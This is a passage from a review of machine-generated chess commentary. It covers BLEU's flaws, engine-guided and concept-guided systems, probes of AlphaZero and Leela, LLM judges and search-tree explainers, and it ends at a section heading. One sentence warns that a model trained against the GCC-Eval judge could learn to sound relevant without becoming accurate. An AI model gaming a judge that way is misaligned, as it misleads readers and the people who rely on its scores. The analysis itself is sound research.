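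The model averages the inputs using these weights and predicts the next word from the result. To write "Black threatens white bishop", for example, it could give most weight to the colour of the moved piece at the first word and to the threatened piece at the last. The weights could at best help explain how the model wrote the sentence. They are unrelated to how Stockfish reached its score, which the model receives as a finished number.

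### BLEU and what it rewards

To score the model's comments, Jhamtani and colleagues used BLEU, a measure that other researchers had introduced in 2002 for machine translation. BLEU compares a text with one that a person wrote and counts the sequences of words they share. Let *p₁* be the share of single words in the output that also occur in the human text, and *p₂*, *p₃* and *p₄* the same for sequences of two, three and four words. Then

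$$\text{BLEU} = B \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

*B* is a brevity penalty. It equals 1 unless the output is shorter than the human text, in which case it is $e^{1 - r/c}$, where *r* is the length of the human text and *c* the length of the output. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

Here is an invented example. White has pushed a pawn to d5, where it attacks a black knight on c6, and Black has to save the knight. A person wrote "this pawn attacks the knight on c6". Two programs comment on the same move:

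| | "this pawn attacks the bishop on c6" | "black's knight must move or be lost" |
|---|---|---|
| True? | no | yes |
| Single words shared | 6 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Pairs shared | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Triples shared | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Sequences of four shared | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| BLEU | 49 | 0 |

The false comment scores much higher because it gets only one word wrong, and BLEU treats the wrong piece name like any other wrong word. Researchers add up the counts over a whole test set, so one comment without shared word pairs does not bring the total to zero, but the false comment still contributes more. Small words can matter even more. One human comment in the dataset is "This is not the best move." A program that left out "not" would reverse the verdict and still score 71 on BLEU-2, a version that counts only single words and pairs.

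Even a perfect BLEU score would not show that the comments are true, because the players who wrote the originals were sometimes wrong. Nearly all the scores are low because people rarely write the same thing about a move. The model's best score for move descriptions was 1.85 out of 100.

Jhamtani and colleagues also asked paid annotators to judge comments on 100 moves from the description category, and counted only the answers of people who had passed two short chess questions. The results allow a direct comparison with BLEU:

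| Source of the comment | BLEU | Judged correct | Move can be inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.72 | 91.5% | 92.9% |
| Comment copied from the most similar move | 1.28 | 52.1% | 42.3% |
| Model with move inputs | 1.41 | 42.3% | 25.3% |
| Model with move and threat inputs | 1.85 | 64.8% | 42.3% |
| Model with all inputs | 1.64 | 67.6% | 36.7% |
| Human player | – | 70.4% | 45.1% |

The template has the lowest BLEU score but is by far the most often correct. It produces sentences like "Black moves the pawn from f7 to f5", which identify the move and are almost certain to be true but explain nothing. Jhamtani and colleagues conclude that their model does about as well as people on this task. The scores support this, but annotators also rejected about 30% of the human comments. The researchers found that many of these comments contained information about the game beyond the move itself,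 so an annotator who saw only one move could not confirm them.

The move-quality template in *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games* printed either "A good move." or "A bad move.", depending on whether Stockfish's score was above a threshold. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest BLEU score on a set of human comments, so the boundary between good and bad depended on what forum members tended to write.

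Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Multimodal Perception to Strategic Reasoning*, surveyed computer-generated commentary on board games, sports and video games. They report that nearly half the work relies only on automatic measures, mostly word overlap, even though such measures agree poorly with human judgements. Some newer studies have language models rate the comments instead.

### How much the engine's score contributed

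With its limits in mind, BLEU can still show whether an input helps the model to predict what people write. Jhamtani and colleagues trained versions of the model with different inputs:

| Category | Move | Move and threats | Move, threats and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move description | 1.41 | 1.85 | 1.64 |
| Move quality | 13.05 | 14.22 | 14.44 |
| Comparison | 3.10 | 3.51 | 1.15 |

The score inputs improved results only for move quality, by 0.22, and made them much worse for comparisons. BLEU might not have shown an improvement if Stockfish's evaluation had removed errors from the comments, but the human ratings for descriptions barely changed either. The share of correct comments rose from 64.8% to 67.6%, and the share from which a reader could infer the move fell.

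The training data is a likely explanation. Players on the forum annotated their moves without necessarily knowing how Stockfish would score them. If a player praises a move that loses a rook, the model receives a terrible score together with the words "a good move", and it can learn from such examples to disregard the score. Lee and colleagues, whose own system is described later in this section, printed this model's assessments of 12 moves from two games. It praised all 12, including two that the engine Leela rated as mistakes and one that Leela rated as an inaccuracy.

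### A neural engine inside the text model

Zang, Yu and Wan (2019), in *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine*, argued that a commentator must be able to play. They replaced Stockfish's final scores with their own neural engine and connected the text models to its internal activations. Like AlphaZero's network, the engine returns a policy and a value. They trained it on 36 million moves from online games between players rated at least 2000, and then on games against itself.

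The engine supplies different information for each category of comment:

| Category | What the text model receives |
|---|---|
| Description | the engine's internal representation of the position, and the move |
| Quality | its representations before and after the move, and the change in winning rate |
| Comparison | the move played and the engine's preferred move, with the position after each |
| Planning | the moves and positions the engine predicts will follow |
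| State of the game | the move played and the predicted continuation |

This system could therefore attempt planning comments, which Jhamtani and colleagues had left out. It predicts the continuation by letting the engine play on against itself.

The researchers then trained the engine and the text models together. The engine's training error for a position *B*, in which a player chose move *M*, is

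$$-\log p(M \mid B) + (v - v')^2$$

where *v* is the engine's estimate of the result and *v′* the actual result. The text models have an error of their own, which is larger the less probable they make the human comment. Joint training reduces both errors at once, so the engine's representation of a position has to be useful for playing and for writing.

Zang and colleagues connected the text to the engine more closely than anyone had before in chess, because their text model takes as input the same numbers the engine uses to calculate its preferences. As with KataGo's ownership map, though, this doesn't prove that a feature named in the comment affected the engine's estimate. Training on the text also changes the engine, so the comments might reflect a slightly different engine from the one that learned to play.

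Training on planning comments poses a further problem, because the model receives the engine's expected continuation but has to reproduce a comment about the human player's plan, which may be entirely different. The model can then match the human comment more closely by ignoring the engine's line and writing something that fits most positions.

Zang and colleagues asked ten people who could play chess well to rate comments from 1 to 5. Some of the results are:

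| Source of the comment | Accuracy | Insight | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human player | 3.88 | 3.58 | 3.84 |
| Template | 4.03 | 3.02 | 3.56 |
| System with the weaker engine | 3.62 | 3.32 | 3.30 |
| System with the stronger engine | 3.74 | 3.49 | 3.49 |
| One system trained on all categories | 3.91 | 3.51 | 3.61 |

The template is again the most accurate, ahead even of the human players. The neural systems do better on insight, defined as whether a comment made appropriate predictions and analysed the position thoroughly. Raters cannot easily judge this without working out the continuations, so their ratings probably depend partly on how insightful a comment sounds.

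The comparison between the two engines comes closest to testing whether the engine matters. The stronger one won 44 of 100 games against the weaker one, drew 55 and lost one. Its comments were also rated higher, and the researchers conclude that a better player makes a better commentator. But the ratings differed by only 0.12 for accuracy and 0.17 for insight, and the published significance tests compare other systems with the one trained on all categories, so they don't test this difference. For planning comments, where the engine's predictions ought to help most, the weaker engine scored slightly higher on standard BLEU (1.07 against 0.99), while the stronger one scored higher on BLEU-2.

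An example from Zang and colleagues shows how difficult it is to see an engine's influence in a single comment. White gives up a pawn on d5 and pushes the queen's pawn. The template produces the comment that White is winning because White is a pawn ahead, but White will lose the extra pawn on the next move. The neural system generates the comment that the push opens the way for the queen and the bishop, which the researchers attribute to its ability to predict future moves. They may be right, but pushing the queen's pawn nearly always opens lines for those pieces, and people must have written this about many games, so a model that had never predicted a move could have learned the same sentence.

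### Control codes

Lee, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines*, found a way around the conflict between what forum players wrote and what an engine would say. In training, the verdict comes from the comment itself. The engine takes over only when the system comments on a new move. The method has three steps:

1. Other models read each human comment and extract control codes: the category, the verdict on the move, any moves it suggests, the names and pronouns it contains, and its length.
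2. A language model learns to write the comment from the position, the move and the codes.
3. For a new move, Leela, an engine similar to AlphaZero, supplies the verdict and the best move. The user chooses the category. The system leaves out the codes for names and pronouns and asks for medium length.

The system determines the verdict by subtracting the winning probability after the move played from the winning probability after Leela's best move, then applying Chess.com's thresholds for move labels to the difference. If White's probabilities are 0.48 and 0.62, the difference is 0.14, and the code is "mistake".

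Suppose again that a forum player praised a move that lost a rook. The code extracted from the comment is "good", so the language model learns to write praise when the code is "good", without having to learn that losing a rook is good. When Leela later supplies the code "mistake", the model writes the kind of comment people wrote about moves they considered mistakes. Because the verdict comes from Leela, it can be much better than those of the people who wrote the training comments.

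Lee and colleagues labelled between 610 and 1,800 comments by hand for each of the three main extraction models. On new comments these models scored between 0.67 and 0.73, where 1 is perfect, so the language model often received a code that did not match the text. The researchers still found the codes accurate enough to control the output.

A larger weakness is that the codes determine only part of the sentence. The appendix prints Leela's codes next to the comments, which makes it possible to see where the system's information ends and its guesswork begins:

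| Move | Leela's code | Comment | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16…f5 | mistake | Calls it a big mistake because White's attack begins | The queen and bishop moves it gives as proof are wrong |
| 17.Rac1 | mistake | Marks it as a mistake and gives a line | The line is wrong |
| 29…Bf1+ | excellent | Praises it for forking the king and bishop | There is no fork |
| 20.Qb5 | best move: 20.g3 | "No better was 20.g3" | Leela preferred 20.g3 |

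In the first three cases the verdict comes from Leela, but the model made up the reason. The f5 comment is plausible because people often criticize a move by describing the attack it allows. Lee and colleagues suggest that the false fork comes from the training data, where the model may have learned to write "fork" whenever a move leads to two attacks at once. They give a similar explanation for a comment that White's queen "moves out of the line of fire". Players often make that queen move when a bishop on g4 is pinning a knight to the queen, but there was no bishop on g4 in this game.

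The last case shows that the commentary can even reverse the engine's recommendation. The model that extracts suggested moves records which moves a person mentioned, but not whether the person thought them better or worse, so the language model learned that a move encoded this way could be either.

Some false reasons are easy to miss. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6 4.Bxc6, Leela's verdict was "good", and the system generated the comment "This is the only move available." Lee and colleagues describe all three of the system's comments on this position as reasonable. But White could have retreated the bishop with 4.Ba4, which the system's own comparison comment recommends.

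### Did readers prefer comments with engine codes?

Lee and colleagues showed crowdworkers three positions from a game, each with a comment from the full system and one from a rival. The workers, who had first solved checkmate puzzles, chose the better commentator. Each figure below is the share of 100 such sequences in which most of the three workers who judged it preferred the full system:

| Category | Against Jhamtani and colleagues' model | Against a model with the position but no codes | Against a model with no information about the game |
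|---|---|---|---|
| Move description | 72% | 59% | 55% |
| Move quality | 75% | 55% | 65% |
| Comparison | 72% | 54% | 67% |

The first column shows a clear improvement on the 2018 model, but the new system's much stronger language model could account for a lot of that improvement. The middle column is a better test of the codes, because it compares the full system with the same kind of language model given the same description of the position. The preference there is weak. With 100 sequences, chance alone could plausibly produce any result from about 40% to 60%. Across all three categories, the full system won 168 of 300 comparisons, and a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in 25.

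The last column gives reason to be cautious about relying on such preferences. That rival was given neither the position nor the move, so its comments could match the game only by luck, yet crowdworkers preferred it in 45% of the comparisons for move descriptions. In a sample of workers' explanations for preferring the full system, 36% mentioned accuracy and 14% strategy, but 42% gave no useful reason.

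Lee and colleagues also report that the codes lower the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the human comments. This is weak evidence that the engine helps, since the codes in that test come from human comments. They supply the verdict and the suggested moves, which should make the rest easier to predict.

The researchers group the remaining errors into two kinds. Logical errors usually involve information missing from the input, such as what can happen on later moves. For example, the system wrote that a queen move protected a rook, attacked b7 and controlled c5. The move did not protect the rook. The input listed attacks on enemy pieces but not which pieces protected each other.

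Grounding errors contradict the position, even though the input lists the square of every piece. To study them, the researchers gave the models unfinished sentences such as "White's bishop on" and checked which of the 64 squares each model gave the highest probability of coming next. A model that received only the list of pieces named a correct square 81% of the time. The full system did so 73% of the time, so its extra inputs made it worse at this task. It was most accurate for pieces that had just moved, which are the ones commentators usually discuss.

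Crowdworkers also sometimes disagreed with accurate comments, apparently because they disagreed with Leela. The researchers point out that human judgement may be a poor standard for a system that is better at the game than its judges.

### What the codes leave out

Suppose that in the invented tree White plays B instead of the better move A, and B allows the strong reply r. Leela's codes contain only "mistake" and the move A, not r, which is why B is bad. The language model has to complete the explanation using the position and what people have written about other mistakes. It may mention r if the threat resembles one that players often discuss. Otherwise it will probably write that B wastes time or weakens the king, and the reader can't tell from the comment whether it gives the real reason.

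Any other engine that gave the same verdict and best move would produce the same codes, whatever its reason for rejecting B. If the language model follows the codes, the commentary can match the engine's verdict and suggested move, but nothing ensures that the rest of the commentary reflects the engine's search or evaluation. Zheng and colleagues find the same weakness across the field, where systems mostly assess how good a move is and don't fully explain why.

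Lee and colleagues propose adding more codes. One sample comment wrongly stated that there was a forced mate in one, and they note that a code for the number of moves to mate would prevent this error. That code would be easy to add because engines already calculate the number. The program could also search the position after B and pass on r as a code. A code for "White's king is unsafe" would be much harder to provide, because Leela evaluates positions with a neural network that has no explicit term for king safety. Someone would first have to find out whether the network represents king safety and whether it affected the value of the position.

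## Concepts read out of neural engines, 2020 to 2025

A commentary program can truthfully give king safety as an engine's reason for a move only if the engine represents king safety somewhere. Until 2020, anyone could check this in Stockfish, because its classical evaluation computed the score from chess concepts hand-written by experts. On 6 August 2020 the developers added a second evaluation, an "efficiently updatable neural network" (NNUE). According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the network works from basic inputs, and the developers trained it on the evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth. Either evaluation could supply the value that the alpha-beta search needs, but the network produces it as a single number rather than as a sum of named parts.

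The network made the engine much stronger. Stockfish's developers wrote that version 12, the first with the network, would typically win at least ten times as many pairs of games against version 11 as it lost. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, a patch in August 2020 made the engine a hybrid that used the network when material was fairly balanced and the classical evaluation otherwise. A program could still print the classical terms, but they no longer affected the score in balanced positions, where readers most need positional reasons. Stockfish's documentation, quoted in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*, says the developers removed the classical evaluation in August 2023, when it was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network. A player with a 250-point advantage scores about 81% of the available points.

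In the invented tree, a neural engine gives only a total score, +0.9 for A and +0.2 for B, so a template program has no evaluation terms to subtract. Researchers have therefore looked inside neural networks for the concepts that older engines' evaluation terms represented.

### How a concept probe works

A concept probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a human concept in a network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to find out whether AlphaZero had learned human concepts without ever seeing a human game. They proceeded as follows:

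1. Write a function that gives the concept's value in any position. For the bishop pair it returns 1 or 0. For mobility it returns a score. The researchers took functions from Stockfish 8's classical evaluation and wrote 116 of their own.
2. Collect positions from human games, remove duplicates and label each one with the function. Most probes had 100,000 positions for training and 30,000 for the final test. For yes-or-no concepts, half the positions were examples of the concept.
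3. Run each position through the network and record the activations at one layer. AlphaZero's network has 20 layers, with 16,384 activations each.
4. Find the weights that best predict the label from these activations, with a penalty that keeps most weights at or near zero. The network itself does not change.
5. Measure how well the probe predicts the labels of the test positions.

If *z* is the list of activations, the probe for a graded concept is

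$$g(z) = w \cdot z + b$$

where *w* and *b* are the learned weights. For a yes-or-no concept, a further function turns the result into a probability. Researchers keep the probe this simple because a more powerful one might work out the concept for itself.

McGrath and colleagues scored graded concepts with *r²*, which compares the probe's errors with those of a guess that is always the average label:

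$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (\text{label} - \text{prediction})^2}{\sum (\text{label} - \text{average label})^2}$$

If three positions have mobility scores of 0, 30 and 60, and the probe predicts 10, 30 and 50, then *r²* is 1 − 200/1800, or about 0.89. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is accuracy rescaled so that guessing gets 0 and perfect accuracy gets 1, so 90% accuracy becomes 0.8.

A high probe score needs a baseline, because the board position already determines the label. The network cannot add information about mobility, but it can make that information easier to extract. McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the raw input, on a network with random weights, and on random labels. If a probe works much better on the trained network than on the raw input or the random-weight network, training has made the concept easier to extract.

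### What the probes found

Many concepts passed this test. In the longer 2021 version of their paper, McGrath and colleagues report an *r²* above 0.75 for Stockfish 8's total score after ten layers and at least 64,000 training steps. Accuracy for many concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps. In the trained network, accuracy typically rose over the early layers and levelled off by about the tenth.

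One probe detected whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move. Its accuracy rose from layer to layer throughout the network, which suggests that the network accounts for some of the opponent's replies before any search begins. If so, search and evaluation are not fully separate. In the invented tree, if r were a simple enough threat, the network might give B a lower score without the search ever visiting r.

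The researchers examined the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 where the probe was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore exchanges because its search looks further ahead during them, but AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through one, so its network has to allow for the next capture. Because the two evaluations do different jobs, labels from one may fit the other badly.

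Other concepts were hard to find. The probe for the number of pawns on the bishop's colour did poorly at every layer, although Crafty's evaluation function had a term for it. The network may not represent the number, or the probe may have missed it. McGrath and colleagues note that the penalty on the probe's weights may make pawn concepts harder to detect, since there are usually more pawns than other pieces and the information is spread over more activations.

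To connect concepts with the network's verdict, they also tried to predict its value *v* directly from the concept scores *c*:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(w \cdot c + b)$$

When the only inputs were differences in the number of each piece, the weights settled near the traditional piece values. When the inputs were Stockfish's broader concepts, material mattered early in training, and king safety, threats and mobility gained weight from about 32,000 steps. Before seeing these results, former world champion Vladimir Kramnik compared games between successive versions of AlphaZero. He thought the main difference between the versions at 32,000 and 64,000 steps was their understanding of king safety. This agreement makes it more likely that king safety affects how AlphaZero plays, but it doesn't show why AlphaZero chose any particular move.

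All of these probes examined the network alone. The move it rates most probable is not necessarily the one AlphaZero plays after a search.

In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) probed Stockfish's network, compared its evaluations with those of Stockfish's hand-written evaluation function, and explained some of the main differences. These differences matter for commentary because, where the two disagree, the terms of the hand-written function add up to a different score from the network's.

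Later work on a different kind of chess network, a transformer, was less encouraging. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that probes detected human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but less accurately in deeper ones. Accuracy also fell on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank and so makes memorized openings useless. The paper presents this drop as evidence that the network's concepts are shallow. That may be right, but a probe can also fail on unfamiliar positions because its own weights don't generalize to them.

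### From concept scores to sentences

*Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (Kim, Goh and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper in this line of work to turn probe results into commentary. Lee and colleagues had given their language model an engine's evaluation and best move. Kim and colleagues' system, Concept-guided Chess Commentary (CCC), adds the concepts that a move affects most, taken from a network of Leela, the AlphaZero-like engine that Lee and colleagues also used.

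Kim and colleagues also took their labels from Stockfish 8, which scored 200,000 Lichess positions for 21 concepts, including material, White's king safety and Black's passed pawns. For each concept, they kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring positions. They then trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups using the activations *z* in layer 40, the last before the network splits into policy and value. The classifier's weights form a concept vector *w*, and a position's concept score is the product *w · z*.

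To decide which concepts to mention, the program compares the scores before and after the move:

$$\Delta = w \cdot z_{\text{after}} - w \cdot z_{\text{before}}$$

Suppose a move raises White's king safety score from 0.4 to 1.3 and mobility score from 0.7 to 0.9, but leaves the space score at 2.0. King safety comes first because it changes most, even though space has the highest score.

The language model, GPT-4o, then receives the leading concepts and the engine's evaluation, which indicates whether to stress the move's advantages or its drawbacks. The prompt also includes sample comments and an instruction to reason step by step. It lists every attack on an enemy piece to make the model less likely to invent one. Kim and colleagues intend the reasoning step partly as a safeguard against wrongly ranked concepts, since it lets the model skip even the concept that the probe put first.

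For a black queen move to d3, for example, the program chose three concepts: pawns, Black's passed pawns and White's king safety. GPT-4o then wrote that the move reinforces the threat of Black's passed pawn on c3 and prepares its advance. Without the concepts, it had incorrectly written that the queen was avoiding exchanges.

The probes classified 91% of test positions correctly on average, from 74% for White's queens to 100% for each side's space. Kim and colleagues left out the middle 90% of positions for each concept, so this accuracy shows that the probes can tell, for example, very safe kings from very unsafe ones. Kim and colleagues take it as evidence that the concepts are reliable, but most moves change king safety only a little, and the ranking depends on these small changes.

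The ranking also leaves out much of what decides an engine's choice. It compares only the positions before and after a single move, so it covers even less of the line than Sadikov and colleagues' templates did. In the invented tree, it would compare the positions before and after B. Unless the network already accounts for r, the comparison would not show that r is what makes B bad. The ranking also does not use the network's value, so it can place a concept that changes a lot but barely affects the evaluation above one that changes little but decides it.

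### Ratings and errors

Five players, with an average Chess.com rapid rating of 1776, rated comments on 50 moves. For each move they saw the original forum comment, one from Jhamtani and colleagues' 2018 model, and three from versions of GPT-4o. These are the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Quality rated | Forum player | 2018 model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with engine | GPT-4o with engine and concepts (CCC) |
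|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Completeness | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Clarity | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Fluency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average length in words | 15.6 | 8.9 | 27.1 | 26.2 | 28.5 |

The full system matched the forum players and the 2018 model on correctness, even though its comments were much longer and gave the raters more chances to find a mistake. Adding the engine's evaluation alone had raised GPT-4o's correctness by only 0.07, and the full system raised it by another 0.17.

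The raters also marked what was wrong with each incorrect comment, and could tick more than one box:

| Type of error | GPT-4o | With engine | With engine and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal move or piece that isn't there | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Tactical or immediate advantage | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Positional or long-term advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Evaluation of the move or position | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

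The concepts may not have caused the improvement, since king safety, space and mobility are mostly positional ideas and positional errors did not fall. Tactical errors fell most, and a list of attacks should help with those. Kim and colleagues describe the version without concepts as GPT-4o with engine evaluations. If that version did not also receive the list of attacks, the list could account for much of the gain.

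An experiment by Kim and colleagues shows more clearly that a concept can help a language model. GPT-4o solved 56.4% of 1,000 puzzles with a checkmate in one move, and 73.6% when the prompt mentioned that there was a mate in one. Being able to use a true concept is useful for correct commentary. But the hint came from the choice of puzzles rather than from a probe, so the experiment doesn't test whether commentary is faithful to Leela.

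A simple control would replace the selected concepts with random ones and leave the rest of the prompt alone. If the ratings stayed the same, the selected concepts would not be responsible for them. Another control would take the concept values straight from Stockfish 8. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this would be somewhat more accurate, but give two reasons for reading the values from Leela. They argue that a strong network may contain knowledge that people lack, and that a network's concepts can help to find the cause of a defect in it. The second reason is stronger, because they trained each vector to reproduce one of Stockfish 8's labels, so the method cannot find a concept that Stockfish 8 lacked.

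### Automatic judges of commentary

Human ratings are slow to collect, so Kim and colleagues also built an automatic judge, GCC-Eval. It asks a GPT model to rate a comment from 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. For relevance and completeness, the prompt includes an engine's evaluation of the move, the expected reply and the best alternatives. The final score weights each rating *s* by the probability the model gives it:

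$$\text{score} = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s \cdot p(s)$$

If the model gives a 4 a probability of 0.7 and a 5 a probability of 0.3, the score is 4.3.

The judge's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.40 for relevance, 0.56 for completeness, 0.44 for clarity and 0.55 for fluency, while BLEU's correlations with the same ratings were all negative. However, GCC-Eval does not rate correctness, which is what a reader most needs to know. The five players who gave the human ratings agreed more on correctness (0.54) than on the other qualities (0.18 to 0.24), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

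The averages for relevance also suggest that the judge is too generous to text written by language models:

| Source of the comment | Human raters | GCC-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Forum player | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 2018 model | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o with engine | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o with engine and concepts | 0.67 | 0.89 |

The players rated plain GPT-4o's comments slightly less relevant than the forum comments, but GCC-Eval scored them much higher. The two sets of scores may not cover exactly the same moves, but that probably wouldn't explain why only GPT-4o scored higher under GCC-Eval than with the players. Kim and colleagues propose using GCC-Eval as a training objective in place of human raters. A model trained that way could learn to sound relevant without becoming more accurate.

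By October 2026, judges had begun to check individual claims. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *GAMECOMMBENCH*, assembled human commentary on five games, including 2,159 chess turns and 2,857 Go turns. Their method sorts each piece of commentary into description, analysis and background. It then breaks the analysis into single claims and the logical links between them, such as cause or contrast, and a language model marks each one true or false. With *N* claims and *E* links, the result is

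$$\text{analytical faithfulness} = \frac{N_{\text{true}} + E_{\text{true}}}{N + E}$$

The comment "B loses a pawn because it allows r" contains two claims and one link. If B allows r but r does not win a pawn, only one claim is true. The link needs both claims to be true, so it fails too, and the score is 1/3. "Faithfulness" here means that the game supports the comment, which is closer to correctness than to agreement with an engine's reasons.

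Six general-purpose models averaged 0.246 over the five games. GPT-5.4 did best with 0.439, and human commentary scored 0.78. These runs used little or no step-by-step reasoning. On a quarter of the chess and Go turns, Zheng and colleagues also tried three models at their maximum reasoning setting:

| Model | Minimal reasoning | Maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.206 | 0.532 |
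| GPT-5.4 | 0.250 | 0.364 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.235 | 0.246 |

More reasoning clearly helped Gemini, but the scores are hard to interpret. Zheng and colleagues describe the check as grounded in the state of the game, but their published prompt gives the judge the commentary, the claims and links, and a list of reference events, and instructs it to use that list as its main evidence. They extract the events from the human comment with the help of the board, and do not describe using a chess or Go engine to check the claims. If a model correctly points out that B allows r but the human commentator did not mention r, the judge may mark the claim false. Human commentary also has an advantage because the list is drawn from it.

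Human annotators agreed with 81% of the judge's decisions about links, the lowest figure for any step they checked. A different language model, used as the judge, ranked the six models in a similar but not identical order. The method can therefore compare models roughly, but it can't replace an engine for checking whether a line works.

### Does the network use the concepts?

None of these judges establishes whether the engine chose the move for the stated reason. Kim and colleagues' method assumes that a concept a probe can read from the network helps explain its decision. The main objection is that a network can contain information without using it.

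Suppose a network's last layer has just two activations, *z₁* and *z₂*, its value is tanh(*z₁*), and *z₂* equals White's king safety. A probe will read king safety perfectly, but changing *z₂* would never change the value. If *z₁* and *z₂* also often rise and fall together, a formula that predicts the value from king safety will give it a large weight, even though the value doesn't depend on it. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes show correlation, not causation, and that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the concept.

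Their results suggest that AlphaZero's evaluation does not directly use imbalance, a Stockfish concept that concerns the mix of pieces each side has. Probes could detect imbalance in AlphaZero's early layers but not in the last one, and its weight in predicting the value was close to zero. Earlier layers may still use it to compute something else.

In *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta*, a thesis on explaining game-playing programs, Pálsson (2024) found that probing results and the importance of concepts were "only moderately correlated". Commentary based on the concepts that probes detect best will therefore often include ones that matter little. In another paper, Pálsson and Björnsson tested several types of probe on a top chess engine because other researchers had begun to question the method's reliability.

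The best reply is that training only rewards the network for predicting moves and results. A mate threat has to be computed from the position, and it is hard to read from an untrained network. If training produces a representation of mate threats that improves layer by layer, that representation probably developed because it helps predict moves and results. This argument is good for concepts that take work to compute, but weaker for simple ones, such as the number of pieces, which the network may just carry forward from its input.

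Even where the argument succeeds, it applies only to the network's play as a whole. A network may depend on king safety in thousands of positions and still rank move A above move B for an unrelated reason. To support commentary on one move, researchers would have to use activation patching, which means changing the activations that represent the concept and checking whether the ranking changes. McGrath and colleagues warn that this is difficult. Changing the activations may put the network into a state that no real position produces, and changing the board instead alters other concepts too. For example, if a queen is pinned to its king, removing the threat to capture it also changes several other facts about the position.

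### Concepts without names

A probe needs labels, so it can find only concepts that someone has already defined. McGrath and colleagues also split AlphaZero's activations into recurring patterns without using labels. They could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers, and they concluded that their list of concepts mainly covered the earlier layers.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero, without human labels, for concepts that people do not yet have. They call this set *M − H*, where *M* is machine knowledge and *H* is human knowledge. Players who study AlphaZero's games mostly find the overlap, *M ∩ H*, because they look for patterns they can recognize. The researchers then used example positions to teach new concepts to four top grandmasters.

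Their success suggests that AlphaZero knows at least some things that the usual chess vocabulary does not cover but that people can learn. These ideas could still be named, since players learned to recognize many patterns before anyone named them, and a grandmaster who has learned a new one from examples might be able to describe it. A successful lesson does not prove that AlphaZero relied on the concept when it chose a particular move.

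Because of this gap, a commentary program can give the wrong reason for a move. Kim and colleagues' system ranks 21 concepts by how much each changes, so one always comes first, even if Leela chooses a move for a reason that none of them covers. The program might then comment that the move improves mobility, which may be true but isn't why Leela chose it. A more faithful program would need to detect when none of its concepts fits. It could then show the reader other positions in which the network responds in the same way, much as Schut and colleagues did with the grandmasters.

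## Explanations built from the recorded search tree, 2020 to 2026

Concept probes examine an engine's network but not its search. In the invented tree, the search examined Black's reply r, so a program that saves the tree can look up r instead of inferring it from concepts. Since 2020, researchers have built several explainers that work this way, all for Monte Carlo tree search. Most explain simpler games, puzzles or planning tasks rather than chess or Go engines.

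In *Explainable Search* (2020), Baier and Kaisers called for research on explaining search trees, which they thought the field had neglected in favour of neural networks. One of their examples was a chess tutor. They argued that a student learns little from hearing which corner of the board mattered most to a move, and would rather know what could happen next and how the program compared the outcomes.

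They also saw that the tree may not contain the best reason for a move. Suppose a student asks why the tutor did not take the opponent's queen. The capture may lose so obviously that the search, guided by built-in chess knowledge, never examined it. The tutor would then have to run a new search to answer.

The following year they described working tools for two board games, Connect Four and Breakthrough, in *Towards Explainable MCTS* (2021). The tools first cut the tree down to a few relevant moves and positions, then summarize what happened in the simulated games below each one. For an event that players care about, such as the capture of a particular piece, the summary is

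$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{move}) = \frac{\text{simulations through the move in which the event occurs}}{\text{simulations through the move}}$$

If a piece is captured in 300 of 400 simulated games after one move and in 90 of 300 after another, the program can report a capture risk of 75% for the first move and 30% for the second. These percentages describe the simulated games, but the search averages only the games' results, so a frequent capture is a reason for the search's choice only if it also changes who wins. Baier and Kaisers's tool for the game Breakthrough therefore also shows how strongly each piece's survival correlates with winning.

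The user can walk through the tree, request more search on a move, or ask why the program did not choose a particular alternative. Baier and Kaisers did not test the tools on users.

### Readers' preferences in SameGame

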